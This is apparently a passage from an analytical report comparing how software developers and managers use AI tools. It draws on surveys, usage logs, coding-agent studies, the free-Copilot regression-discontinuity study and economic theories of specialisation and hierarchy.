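The costs of doing each task by hand assume a 2% chance of missing an error in the function and a 3% chance in the appraisal. AI saves time on both tasks, but once the cost of missed errors is included, it is worth using only for the function. The developer can check much of the function by running tests, while the manager has to compare the appraisal with notes and colleagues' comments. A missed error in an appraisal could also lead to an unfair pay decision and a formal complaint.

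Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, built a mathematical model with the same elements. A worker chooses whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. A small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead them to completely different choices.

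The worker's best choice may also be bad for the employer, who usually loses more from a failure. Suppose the manager bears only a fifth of the cost of a missed error in the appraisal, or 60 of the 300 minutes:

| | Cost to the manager | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| AI, with checking | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| AI, without checking | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Managers benefit most when they don't check the AI's output, even though this gives the worst result overall. They might therefore use AI heavily for work that is hard to check, if someone else bears the consequences of most mistakes.

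Some evidence suggests that checking AI output matters to managers. Of the Microsoft product managers who supervised nobody, 47% told Ulloa and colleagues that concerns about quality or accuracy limited their use of AI. One said they couldn't trust the output without "a way to quickly validate" it. The effort of checking would also help explain why program and product managers ask Copilot to refine text more often than to generate it, since they can quickly check an edit to their own words.

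A message to a colleague may take only two minutes to write by hand, so AI can't save much time on it. This could explain why Google's figure for internal communication is low even though such messages are easy to check.

Summaries are harder to explain, since about half of the product managers used AI for them even though checking them properly takes effort. The managers may skip the check, or a missed detail may do little harm. The formula fits either explanation. This is a weakness, because it can fit almost any pattern of use unless researchers measure the effort of checking and the harm from missed details.

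Nobody seems to have measured all these costs for developers and managers. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician who examined medical images. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time per case but got 15 of 38 cases fully right, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. People also act on their own estimates of these costs, and the developers in METR's first experiment were wrong about whether AI saved them time.

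### How product managers decide what to delegate

Ulloa and colleagues asked Microsoft's product managers how they decided what to give to AI, and grouped the answers into a framework. It has three considerations (identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics), each of which applies to the individual, the team and the organisation. The table rephrases the framework as questions a product manager might ask:

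| | Identity | Accountability | Personal and social dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Is this task part of what I'm good at? | Will I have to answer for mistakes? | How will I feel about not doing it myself? |
| Team | How does my team normally do this? | What do my colleagues rely on me for? | Will they approve of my using AI? |
| Organisation | Does the company see itself as a leader in AI? | Does this fit its rules on privacy and security? | Does it encourage people to experiment? |

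People readily let AI take over formatting and summarising meeting notes, which they didn't see as central to who they were. They were more reluctant to let it take over specifications and journey maps (descriptions of the steps a customer goes through), because they would have to answer for mistakes. A former journalist kept writing by hand to preserve a personal voice, and another respondent said of AI-written text, "It's not my craft anymore".

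Some people delegated work they still had to answer for. One product manager had AI write a newsletter that went out under the manager's own name, so any mistakes would reflect badly on the manager.

Teams could override these preferences. One respondent's leaders still expected someone to take meeting notes and send them round, even though Copilot could produce them. Another felt discouraged by "anti-AI" colleagues. A third spent a lot of time checking and improving the work of colleagues who had apparently used AI without revising the results.

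At the organisational level, many respondents were proud that Microsoft tried its own AI products before customers did, and this gave them a reason to use the products often. Others wanted the company to slow down to protect privacy and security, even if it lost its lead.

The framework describes the reasons people gave, but Ulloa and colleagues did not try to count how often each reason determined their choice. Stated reasons may also differ from behaviour. For example, some product managers wanted to write specifications themselves, but most used AI on documents of some kind, perhaps mainly for editing.

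### Do developers reason the same way?

Developers also want to keep control of important decisions, but they use AI more on work they feel accountable for. Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and analysed 860 responses. The developers rated how valuable and demanding tasks were, how far the tasks matched their identity, and how accountable they felt for the result. They also reported how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used it.

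The researchers then estimated how each rating related to AI use while holding the others constant. The table gives the change that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each rating, also in standard deviations:

| Rating of the task | Openness to AI support | Reported AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | +0.12 | +0.09 |

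These are modest relationships. Experience with AI was a much stronger predictor of use, at +0.41.

Developers seem to treat AI as an extra check on work where mistakes matter. One wanted it to find bugs and security problems that a human reviewer might miss. But another wouldn't leave the final code review to AI, because "my approval puts my name on it". Accountability predicted AI use only among developers who were keener on new technology, so others may find that AI adds more risk than it removes.

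Developers were less open to AI on tasks they identified with, but they used it more for those tasks. They may use it for the tedious parts of a task they enjoy without wanting to hand over the whole task. Job content could also explain the higher use here, since someone who writes code all day probably identifies with coding and has more chances to use AI for it than someone who codes once a month. Choudhuri and colleagues controlled for experience and allowed for differences between types of task, but not for how often each developer did a task.

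Product managers seem to avoid AI where they are accountable, while developers use it more. The methods may explain part of this contrast, because Ulloa and colleagues relied on interviews and written comments, while Choudhuri and colleagues relied on ratings. Part of the difference may also be real. Developers can ask AI to look for faults in code and then confirm them by running it, but faults that AI finds in a product strategy can't be checked that way.

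Identity is a poor explanation for the difference between the groups. Developers use AI more for code than for documents, and product managers do the reverse. Yet 97% of the developers said coding fitted their identity, compared with 31% for documentation and 35% for communicating with stakeholders, and some product managers saw writing as their craft. If people mainly kept AI away from work they identified with, both groups would show the opposite pattern.

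Identity may still affect which parts of their jobs people hand over to AI. According to SlashData's *AI in the developer workflow*, developers relied on AI most for code comments, documentation and tests, largely because they were willing to give up necessary but unrewarding work.

### Access and pressure

Managers might write less code with AI simply because employers buy coding tools for developers rather than for them. But access can't fully explain the difference at Microsoft. By the time of the survey, the company had been giving staff licences for AI tools for more than three years, yet only 12% of the product managers who supervised nobody used AI to build prototypes or write code.

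Knowing what to do with the tools may matter more. When Ulloa and colleagues asked for further comments on barriers, the most common theme was a lack of knowledge about using AI. One person wanted examples that fitted their particular role, and another wanted sessions on the AI tools that developers use.

*The AI4Agile Practitioners Report 2026* (Wolpers, 2026) similarly found that 83% of 289 Scrum Masters, product managers and others who organise software work used AI, but most spent 10% or less of their time with it because they didn't know where it fitted. By comparison, the median AI user in Google's survey spent two hours with it on their most recent working day, or about a quarter of an eight-hour day. The samples aren't closely comparable, but code completion offers developers suggestions as they type, whereas project managers have to think of a use for AI first.

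Developers and managers could also differ in how much they are encouraged to use AI, but the best-known figures cover only product managers. In the survey by Ulloa and colleagues, 68% of those who managed people said they encouraged their staff to use AI, while 47% of individual contributors said their manager encouraged them. The gap may arise because managers exaggerate, because staff don't notice the encouragement, or because the managers who answered a survey about AI were more enthusiastic about it than those who didn't. One in four managers mentioned pressure from their own leaders to get people using AI.

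Developers report a lot of pressure. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries, published in October 2026 by the technology company Adaptavist:

| Statement | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal measure of performance | 58% |
| I use AI more than necessary in order to meet my employer's expectations | 52% |
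| My employer judges me on how much I use AI rather than on the quality of my work | 47% |
| I worry about losing my job if I don't use AI | 37% |

The 52% figure doesn't support the claim in Sugue's article that half of developers use AI mainly to show managers that they are adopting it. A developer who would use AI for 20 tasks a week anyway, and uses it for two more to look good, uses it more than necessary but not mainly to look good.

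Pressure to use AI weakens the link between using it and saving time. If using AI adds ten minutes to a task but helps at the next performance review, a developer may reasonably use it anyway. Usage figures for developers may therefore overstate how useful they find AI.

Pressure to use AI could explain the difference between developers and managers only if it pushed them towards different tasks. A target for AI use in general would not obviously do that, but a target based on code might. The company that told staff to double their merged pull requests gave developers a reason to use AI for code. Adaptavist surveyed only developers, so its results don't show whether managers feel less pressure. DORA asks people in all jobs how mandatory AI use feels, so Google could probably compare developers' answers with managers'.

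### Managers and management tasks in Anthropic's survey

Job content may not be the main reason the two groups use AI differently, because managers seem to use it mostly for tasks other than management. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. People in management occupations made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. For computing and mathematical occupations, the two shares were similar, at around 30%.

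Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. It adds that many respondents, especially experienced ones, named judgement and management as things AI can't do. If managers accounted for 23% of sessions, management tasks would make up at most 17% of their use (4% ÷ 23%), assuming that managers ran every management session.

But managers may account for far fewer than 23% of sessions. The survey counts each person once, however much they use Claude, and managers in the ChatGPT Enterprise logs sent fewer messages than average. If managers accounted for only 8% of sessions, management tasks could be half of their use. The 4% also appears to describe Claude sessions in general, not just the respondents' sessions. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions and doesn't claim that its respondents are representative, so managers may have been more likely to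 answer.

Many of the "managers" may also have had no staff. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), based on earlier interviews, reports that respondents in management occupations were mostly entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. Someone who runs a one-person company has to build the website, write the adverts and do the accounts, so their use of AI would closely fit their job even though little of it would count as management.

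Anthropic's method of labelling tasks could lower the figure further, because it matches each task to the occupation that typically does it, regardless of who is using Claude. A manager's use of Claude to reword an appraisal could count as editing, as it may have in the Copilot logs, and a manager's work on a budget could count as an accountant's.

Much of management may also never involve an AI tool, because it consists of meetings, decisions and conversations with staff. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that management tasks made up only 5% of Claude use at the start of 2025 and fell to 3% by August.

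Some managers are certainly using Claude for work outside their usual jobs, including code. But the gap between 23% and 4% can't show how many, and it isn't strong evidence against job content as an explanation. Anthropic could test this much better with the data it has already linked, by reporting what the managers in its survey did in their own sessions and separating those who supervise staff from those who don't.

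### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Differences in job content are the best-supported explanation. The official lists of tasks for developers and project managers overlap only partly, and in Google's data the share of people who do a task varies far more than their use of AI for it. This explanation also requires the fewest assumptions, because people use AI only for work they do. The evidence lacks a comparison of developers and managers who do the same task.

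The next explanation is the effort of checking AI output. It is a good explanation for why developers hand over whole functions while managers more often ask for edits, and some product managers say that quick checking matters to them. But the evidence is indirect, and the explanation will be hard to test until someone measures checking time and missed errors in both jobs.

Access to AI tools and pressure to use them rank third among the explanations. Both probably affect how much people use AI, and targets based on code could push developers to use it for coding in particular. However, product managers at Microsoft rarely used AI for code despite years of access, and no survey has compared the pressure on the two groups.

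Accountability and identity are the weakest explanation for the difference between developers and managers, although researchers have studied them in the most detail. They help explain why a developer insists on approving the final code and why a product manager won't let AI write a strategy. But reluctance to hand over the core of one's job would make both groups use AI less for their core work, and that is the work they use it for most.

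## Managers who code and developers who direct agents

The gap between how developers and managers use AI is probably narrowing, mostly because some managers have begun to produce code with coding agents. Developers now put more of their effort into deciding what to build and checking the result, which resembles part of a manager's job, though not managing people. To measure the change, researchers would have to survey the same developers and managers at two points in time. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence is only indirect.

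### Who decides what in a coding session

People who use a coding agent can leave many or few of the decisions to it. To find out how they usually divide them, Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each of the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it studied. The model sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), then judged whether the user or Claude had made each one.

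Suppose a product manager asks Claude Code to add the online shop's cancellation button. The model might produce this list:

| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cancellation button on the order page | planning | user |
| Refund the original payment method | planning | user |
| Allow cancellation until the warehouse prints the last label | planning | Claude |
| Call the work finished once a gift-card refund passes a test | planning | user |
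| Reuse the shop's existing refund code | execution | user |
| Which files to change | execution | Claude |
| How to look up an order's labels | execution | Claude |
| What to name the new functions | execution | Claude |
| Which commands to run | execution | Claude |

The user made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). These shares are close to the averages Anthropic found, about 70% for planning and 20% for execution.

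The averages give every decision equal weight. Claude's one planning decision in the table is the misunderstanding from the earlier example, where the shop wanted to refuse cancellations after the first label. That decision could cost the shop more than the other eight combined. The model might also leave it off the list, because nobody in the session mentioned the choice.

Claude takes fewer actions per instruction when users keep more of the decisions. It took about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Anthropic gives these figures for all users together, so they don't show whether managers leave more decisions to Claude than developers do.

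The 70% and 20% figures describe delegation, which is only one part of management. A manager who sets a task and lets a developer choose the method would divide decisions in much the same way, as would a customer ordering a new kitchen.

### Do managers succeed as often as developers?

Anthropic also estimated how often sessions succeeded. It used one model to classify, from the transcript, whether the user had achieved their goal. It used another to detect evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit (a change saved to the project's history) or a message from the user confirming that the result worked. A session counts as a "verified success" if the first model classified it as successful and the second detected at least one strong piece of evidence.

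Among sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. These rates exclude successes that left no evidence, such as when someone gets a working script and closes the window without running a test, saving a commit or thanking Claude. If we include partial successes and ignore the evidence requirement, the rates for the two groups are 89% and 88%.

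Management had the highest rate of verified success among the ten largest occupational groups, slightly above software. Anthropic suggests that skill in managing people may carry over to directing an agent, but warns that managers may simply be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

Managers could match developers' rate of verified success just by being slightly more likely to say that something worked. Suppose half of all sessions succeed in both groups. For every 100 sessions by developers, 32 of the successes include passing tests or a commit, and two more include only a message like "great, that works". For every 100 by managers, the numbers are 27 and eight. Verified success is then 34% for developers and 35% for managers, even though the developers' successes more often left evidence in the code. The measure may also favor developers, because they save commits out of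 habit, while a manager making a small tool may never save one. Anthropic could largely settle this by reporting each kind of evidence separately for each occupation.

It is also unclear who these managers are. A model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary, with instructions not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job. For example, a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. But the clues that someone is a manager may include how they specify and delegate tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that such clues tend to accompany success, so the model may have classified some people as managers partly because they give good instructions.

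The official category of management occupations also includes people who run software departments, many of whom used to be developers. If they make up much of the group, the result may mean only that former developers do about as well as current ones.

Selection probably inflates the results for everyone outside software. A sales manager who installs a coding agent is likely to be unusually keen on technology, and one who gives up after two failures contributes only two sessions. Managers may also attempt easier projects, and the comparison of occupations doesn't appear to adjust for difficulty. The figures are good evidence that people outside software can get code written when they choose to try, but a poor guide to how a typical manager would do if told to start coding.

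### Knowing the problem

Expertise made a bigger difference than occupation. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An experienced developer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script must enforce and noticed when it broke one.

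| Rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind, subject, month, estimated value and whether the person worked in a software occupation. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. When a session hit a problem, such as an error or a failed test, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

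Experts also got more work out of each instruction, about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of this difference seems to come from the work they chose. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Experts therefore got about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output as novices, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before the adjustment.

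The effect of expertise on success may be overestimated as well, because both ratings come from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a request and keeps correcting the user, the user looks less expert and the session is more likely to fail. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from failed sessions lowering the expertise ratings. Rating users only on their first message, before anything has gone wrong, would reduce this problem.

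Even so, the result helps explain how managers can do well. A product manager who knows the shop's refund rules can specify the cancellation feature and notice when the feature breaks a rule. The same manager might be a novice at deciding how to store customers' card details.

### Engineering managers' own code

Among managers, engineering managers should find it easiest to code with agents, because most of them can already read code. Managers at the company that He and colleagues studied wrote about 86% more pull requests once they used AI.

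A much larger figure comes from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. In *AI Impact Report*, Reock (2026) reported that engineering managers were producing four times as much code as six months earlier. His explanation is harder to follow. Managers who used AI daily had submitted twice as many pull requests in the previous quarter, and Reock wrote that this figure had now doubled again.

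*The Untapped Lever in Your AI Adoption Strategy*, a marketing article about DX's findings, gives managers who rarely or never use AI as the comparison group for "twice as many". The data behind the newer figure cover only four months, from October 2025 to January 2026, according to DX's *AI-assisted engineering* (2026). If the figure compares two groups of managers, agents may not have caused the difference, because managers who enjoy coding would probably both use agents more and submit more code.

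A fourfold rise in managers' pull requests, even if real, could be small in absolute terms, because managers typically start from a low level. A manager who goes from one pull request a quarter to four has added three. Reock reports in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that the median engineer went from 1.42 to 1.94 complexity-weighted pull requests a week over four quarters. That 37% rise adds about seven a quarter.

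The direction of the change is more certain than its size. In DX's podcast *AI in engineering* (2026), Reock reported that managers' output had kept rising in the second quarter. His colleague Brian Houck thought this was because managers could now fit coding into shorter stretches of time.

*Coding at work (after a decade away)*, an account by the chief technology officer (CTO) of Imprint, a company with about 50 engineers, supports this explanation. The CTO merged 104 pull requests in a little over six months, more than in the previous ten years. Understanding enough of the code to change it used to take long blocks of time, which someone who manages other managers rarely has. With an agent, the CTO can check on a task between meetings, review the code and suggest what to do next, and needs only another hour or two a week for harder questions.

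Many of the 104 changes were tiny, and none was the most urgent or difficult work. The officer takes on time-sensitive work only if it is small enough to finish the same day, and otherwise picks useful jobs that the teams can't get to. A senior person who writes code without monitoring its release and fixing its faults is "stealing time from the team". People also find it hard to criticise an executive's code, so the officer tries to act on any feedback they give.

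Before agents, the officer had stopped coding because an hour spent hiring another engineer did more for the company than an hour spent coding. Coding takes less time with agents, but hiring is still as valuable. The officer now thinks the main benefit of coding is understanding the software better, which makes it possible to make large decisions faster and small ones without interrupting an engineer.

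Only 12% of the Microsoft product managers who had no staff used AI to prototype or write code in 2025. As of April 2026, Reock had not spoken to any company that had reorganised because its managers were coding again.

### Tasks that cross between occupations

OpenAI has looked for this kind of change across a wider range of jobs. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users whose occupations were known. It defines "task crossover" as using AI for work historically associated with another occupation.

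An AI model matched each message to a work activity in O*NET. The researchers then divided the messages into three groups:

| Type of task | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Common to many occupations, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Associated with the sender's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Associated with another occupation (task crossover) | 16.8% |

Crossover makes up 16.8% of all messages, or about one in six. Its share rises to 43.5% (16.8 ÷ 38.6) if we leave out the tasks common to many occupations.

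Engineering is mostly a source of tasks for other people. Chin and Richmond calculated how much of each group's use concerned other occupations' tasks, and how often its own tasks appeared in other groups' messages:

| Occupation | Its messages about other occupations' tasks | Other groups' messages about its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |

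The engineers' 18.5% is low even though crossover averages 16.8% overall, because the two figures use different methods. For the table, the researchers assigned each task to the single occupation it most resembled, even if it was also a normal part of the sender's job. Under the stricter definition of crossover, engineering is one of only three groups, out of eight, in which people's own tasks outnumber other occupations' tasks.

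One of the most common engineering tasks in every other group was troubleshooting computer applications, which could include asking why a spreadsheet won't open, so the 7.4% doesn't mean that lawyers and sales staff are writing software on that scale. Chin and Richmond also can't tell whether anyone used the answers, whether they were good or whether an engineer checked them. If a marketer asks for a script, can't run it and calls a developer, the marketer's messages still count as crossover.

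A bigger limitation for comparing developers with managers is that management is not one of the study's eight occupational groups. If a developer asked ChatGPT to schedule a project, Chin and Richmond would probably classify the message as common to many occupations. They would probably drop a message about a task found mainly in management. Their method can therefore detect people in other occupations taking on engineering tasks, but not developers taking on management tasks.

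The messages also came from individual ChatGPT accounts, so they leave out the code that engineers write with other tools. As a result, they probably overstate the share of engineers' AI use that involves tasks from other occupations.

Crossover was somewhat more common in small workplaces. Among people who sent a typical number of messages, it made up 18.9% of use in workplaces with two to five account holders and 16.3% in those with more than 100. People in small firms may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. If so, they may have been doing these tasks before, only more slowly, and records of AI use alone can't show that their jobs have changed.

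### Demos before requirements, and developers who write them

Interviews give better evidence of how the jobs themselves are changing, but they cover far fewer people. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. One said that a product manager now builds a demo first, perhaps before writing any requirements, because it takes so little effort. At the online shop, the product manager would show the warehouse a working cancellation button instead of a document about one.

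Another interviewee said that everyone was now "basically a full-stack engineer", someone who works on every layer of a program, from the screens customers see to the database behind them. The interviewee added that people sometimes no longer needed to collaborate and just let AI help. This changes how work is divided among different kinds of developers, rather than between developers and managers.

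All 20 interviewees build coding agents for a living, and 15 work for large technology companies, so they are probably well ahead of most of the industry. The researchers list them as applied scientists, infrastructure engineers and managers, so the remark about product managers may well be second-hand. Some of the blurring of roles they described is specific to their work, which combines research on AI models with ordinary engineering. Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other people who had built agents, and at least 71% agreed with each change the researchers had identified, including shrinking role boundaries.

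For their master's thesis, *Redefining the Developer Role*, Falck and Sundell (2026) interviewed 25 staff at Husqvarna, a large Swedish manufacturer, in February and March 2026. Developers described taking over tasks from project managers and from product owners, who decide what a team should build next. Most interviewees, including managers, expected these roles to merge.

Of the 18 developers, nine saw themselves mainly as code reviewers or software architects, seven still saw themselves as coders, and two were unsure. Most of the coders worked on embedded software, which runs inside machines. AI tools were less useful to them because their code is specific to the hardware and mostly missing from the models' training data.

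Their reported use of AI supports only part of this account:

| Phase of work | Managers using AI for it (of 4) | Developers and testers using AI for it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 11 |
| Writing code | 0 | 19 |
| Testing | 0 | 17 |

About half of the developers and testers planned with AI, which fits the idea that they now do more before coding starts. But only two of the 21 used it for requirements, the task closest to a product owner's job. Some may have discussed requirements with colleagues instead. Others, who wrote detailed specifications for agents, may have counted that as planning. None of the four managers used AI to write code, so at Husqvarna developers seem to be taking on managers' work more than managers are taking on developers' work, the reverse of what DX reports.

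Falck and Sundell warn that developers may not fully absorb the other roles, and say companies need to decide again who is responsible for what. Unger, Valarini and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company SAP, reached a similar view in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles*. After interviewing 20 experts and holding a workshop with 24 people, they concluded that SAP must revise its chart of the people who use its development platform, which sorts them partly by how much code they write.

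### Does every developer become a manager?

Some writers argue that directing agents turns developers into managers. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, describes a change from a "tool-and-operator model to a manager-and-team dynamic". He argues that as code becomes abundant, an engineer's value lies more in specifying what is wanted, exercising judgement and taking responsibility for the result. Alenezi combined existing research rather than collecting new data, and he presents his main claims as propositions for others to test.

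Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, provide some relevant data. In August and September 2026 they asked 171 people who use coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. Five of the tasks have clear counterparts in managing people:

| Part of managing | Task in the survey | Mainly the person | Both equally | Mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
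| Setting the standard | deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Dividing up the work | splitting it into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Delegating | implementing a change and running checks on it | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Checking | reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Approving | judging that a change is ready to release | 86% | 8% | 6% |

The respondents would keep the decisions at the beginning and end of the work and hand over most of the work in between, much as a manager might. They would also hand over some tasks that a manager often keeps, such as dividing up the work. Ververs and colleagues, who studied the 2025 writings of four early users of agents, had found that people divided up the work themselves.

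These answers are about who should do each task, so actual practice may differ. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, mostly reached people in Germany, and don't treat the sample as representative.

Specifying work for an agent is similar to delegating it to a person, because both require explaining things one would otherwise just do. Falck and Sundell cite earlier research that makes this comparison. But an employee learns a great deal without being told. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a developer can ask a colleague why some code looks the way it does, but the model can't. Some teams therefore set up their agents to stop and ask a person for missing information instead of guessing.

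Checking an agent's work also differs from checking a developer's. A manager who has worked with a developer for three years knows which of her changes need a second look. The developer also has reasons to get them right that an agent lacks, including her reputation and her next pay rise. Nearly all the people Ververs and colleagues surveyed agreed that developers must answer for their agents' mistakes. A manager also answers for a team's mistakes, but can hold the employee responsible as well.

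Much of people management has no counterpart in directing agents. Choosing a coding agent is more like buying a tool than hiring someone, since there is no candidate to persuade and no notice period if the choice turns out badly. A developer doesn't have to motivate an agent, plan its career or deny it a promotion. Two agents may make incompatible changes to the same file, but resolving the conflict is a technical job. If warehouse and sales staff disagree about when to stop accepting cancellations, somebody still has to talk to both.

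Developers who direct agents are therefore more like product managers, or senior developers who plan and review a team's work without formally managing anyone, than like people managers. Even this narrower description doesn't fit every developer. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 69 of the 240 respondents whose use the researchers could classify did not regularly use coding agents, even though the researchers had advertised the survey in online groups about AI and software engineering.

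## What the patterns imply for the division of labour

If a product manager can build a demo and a developer can hand a whole feature to an agent, companies may need to change how many of each they employ and what work each does. Usage figures can't settle this. The best causal evidence is about a code completion tool from 2022. Developers with free access to it did relatively more coding and less project management. Theories of specialisation and hierarchy make conflicting predictions, depending on what they assume about AI. More recently, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases, so deciding what to build and checking the result probably matter more than before.

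### Free Copilot for some developers

Developers who choose to use AI probably differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, avoided this problem by using GitHub's rule for who got free access to its code completion tool, GitHub Copilot. When GitHub launched Copilot to the public in June 2022, it ranked open-source projects by popularity using a secret formula and gave free access to the maintainers of those above a cutoff.

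The researchers used regression discontinuity. Suppose the cutoff came after the 1,000th project. Maintainers of project 990 would have got Copilot free and those of project 1,010 wouldn't, although the projects were about equally popular. Maintainers didn't know the formula, so they couldn't push their project past the cutoff. The researchers fitted one line to the coding shares of developers within 100 places above the cutoff and another to those within 100 places below it. If free access made no difference, the lines should meet at the cutoff, so any gap there is the estimated effect.

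Hoffmann and colleagues counted actions on GitHub, not hours. Coding included submitting code and starting new projects. Project management included discussing and assigning issues, but also reviewing other people's code.

| | Share of actions without free access | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.4% | +5.4 | +12.4% |
| Project management | 40.2% | −10.0 | −24.9% |

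Published versions of these figures differ. Eastwood, in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, gives starting shares of 44% and 37%, which are averages for a wider group of developers. The 24.9% fall in project management is relative to the 40.2% share near the cutoff, so the estimated fall is 10 percentage points; applying it to 37% would give about 9. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) gives the changes as 5.4% and 10%, but these should be percentage points. After adjusting for developers' experience and other characteristics, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated changes of 4.1 and 8.9 points.

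Developers with free access to Copilot also worked with about 17 fewer people than those without it, who worked with 22. They closed more issues but reviewed less code and asked for fewer reviews. The researchers think these developers were asking Copilot for help instead of other people.

These findings are dated, because the Copilot studied was based on GPT-3 and the data end in July 2024, before coding agents were common. By then the effects had shrunk to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management, or roughly 1 and 3 percentage points. The project management was also unlike most managers' work. A maintainer answers strangers' questions and decides whether to accept their code, but has no staff to appraise and usually no budget.

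### Can so few users explain so large an effect?

The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because few developers took up the offer of free Copilot access. Maintainers found out they were eligible only if they applied to GitHub. Near the cutoff, about 16% of developers with free access used Copilot at some point in the first year, compared with 10% of those without it.

The 10-point fall in project management is an average over everyone with free access, including the 84% who never used Copilot. If only the users changed their behaviour, they must have cut project management by about 62 points on average (10 ÷ 0.161), although it originally made up only about 40% of the average developer's actions. By the same calculation, each user would have worked with over 100 fewer people.

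Copilot may have affected non-users too. If one maintainer used it to close issues quickly, the others would have had fewer to discuss, though this seems unlikely to explain most of the effect. Projects on either side of the cutoff may also have differed in some way the researchers missed. But they found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and other statistical methods also showed a shift towards coding, so Copilot may well have caused some of the change.

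### When specialising pays

A company that divides work between product managers, developers and testers gains from their expertise but has to coordinate them. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that coordination costs usually limit specialisation more than the size of the market does. One of their examples is that most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would have to coordinate the child's care.

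In their model, output per person is the gain from specialising minus the cost of coordination, and both grow with the number of specialists. The best team size is the point where one more specialist would add as much cost as benefit. Suppose the gain is 10 × n^0.5 and the cost is 2.5 × n, where n is the number of specialists:

| What AI changes | Best number of specialists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
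| It halves the cost of coordination | 16 |
| It makes expertise matter less (the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.25) | 1 |
| Both | 2 or 3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same theory can support opposite forecasts. If AI mainly writes handover notes and status reports, specialists can coordinate with less effort, and jobs should become narrower. If it mainly lets a product manager write passable code, there is less to gain from employing a separate developer, and jobs should become broader.

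Becker and Murphy also argued that growth in general knowledge increases specialisation by making people better at acquiring specialised skills. This would apply to AI if developers used it to become deeper experts, but not if they used it instead of an expert, as people in small workplaces may do when they use AI for another occupation's tasks.

### Who solves the hard problems

In another group of theories, which the economist Luis Garicano helped develop, managers solve the problems their staff can't. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), the number of layers in such a hierarchy and the number of people each manager supervises depend on the costs of acquiring knowledge and of passing problems upwards.

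Suppose each developer has ten problems a week, solves eight and takes two to a manager, who spends an hour on each. A manager with 40 hours a week for this can support 20 developers. If AI solves half of the problems that developers would have taken to the manager, the manager can support 40. If AI instead lets each developer take on twice as much work, with twice as many problems, the manager can support only ten. If it does both, the number stays at 20.

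So the prediction depends on whether AI reduces the share of problems that need a manager by more than it increases the number of problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models AI both as an adviser and as a worker that attempts problems itself. When agents are the workers, a developer can take on the manager's role and handle the problems the agents can't solve.

In that model, a firm never uses AI for both roles, because an AI adviser would know how to solve only the same problems as an AI worker. Real companies do have AI review AI-written code, which can still catch slips. But the theory gives a good reason to keep a person as the adviser when the AI worker lacks the knowledge it needs, as with the shop's two-parcel orders.

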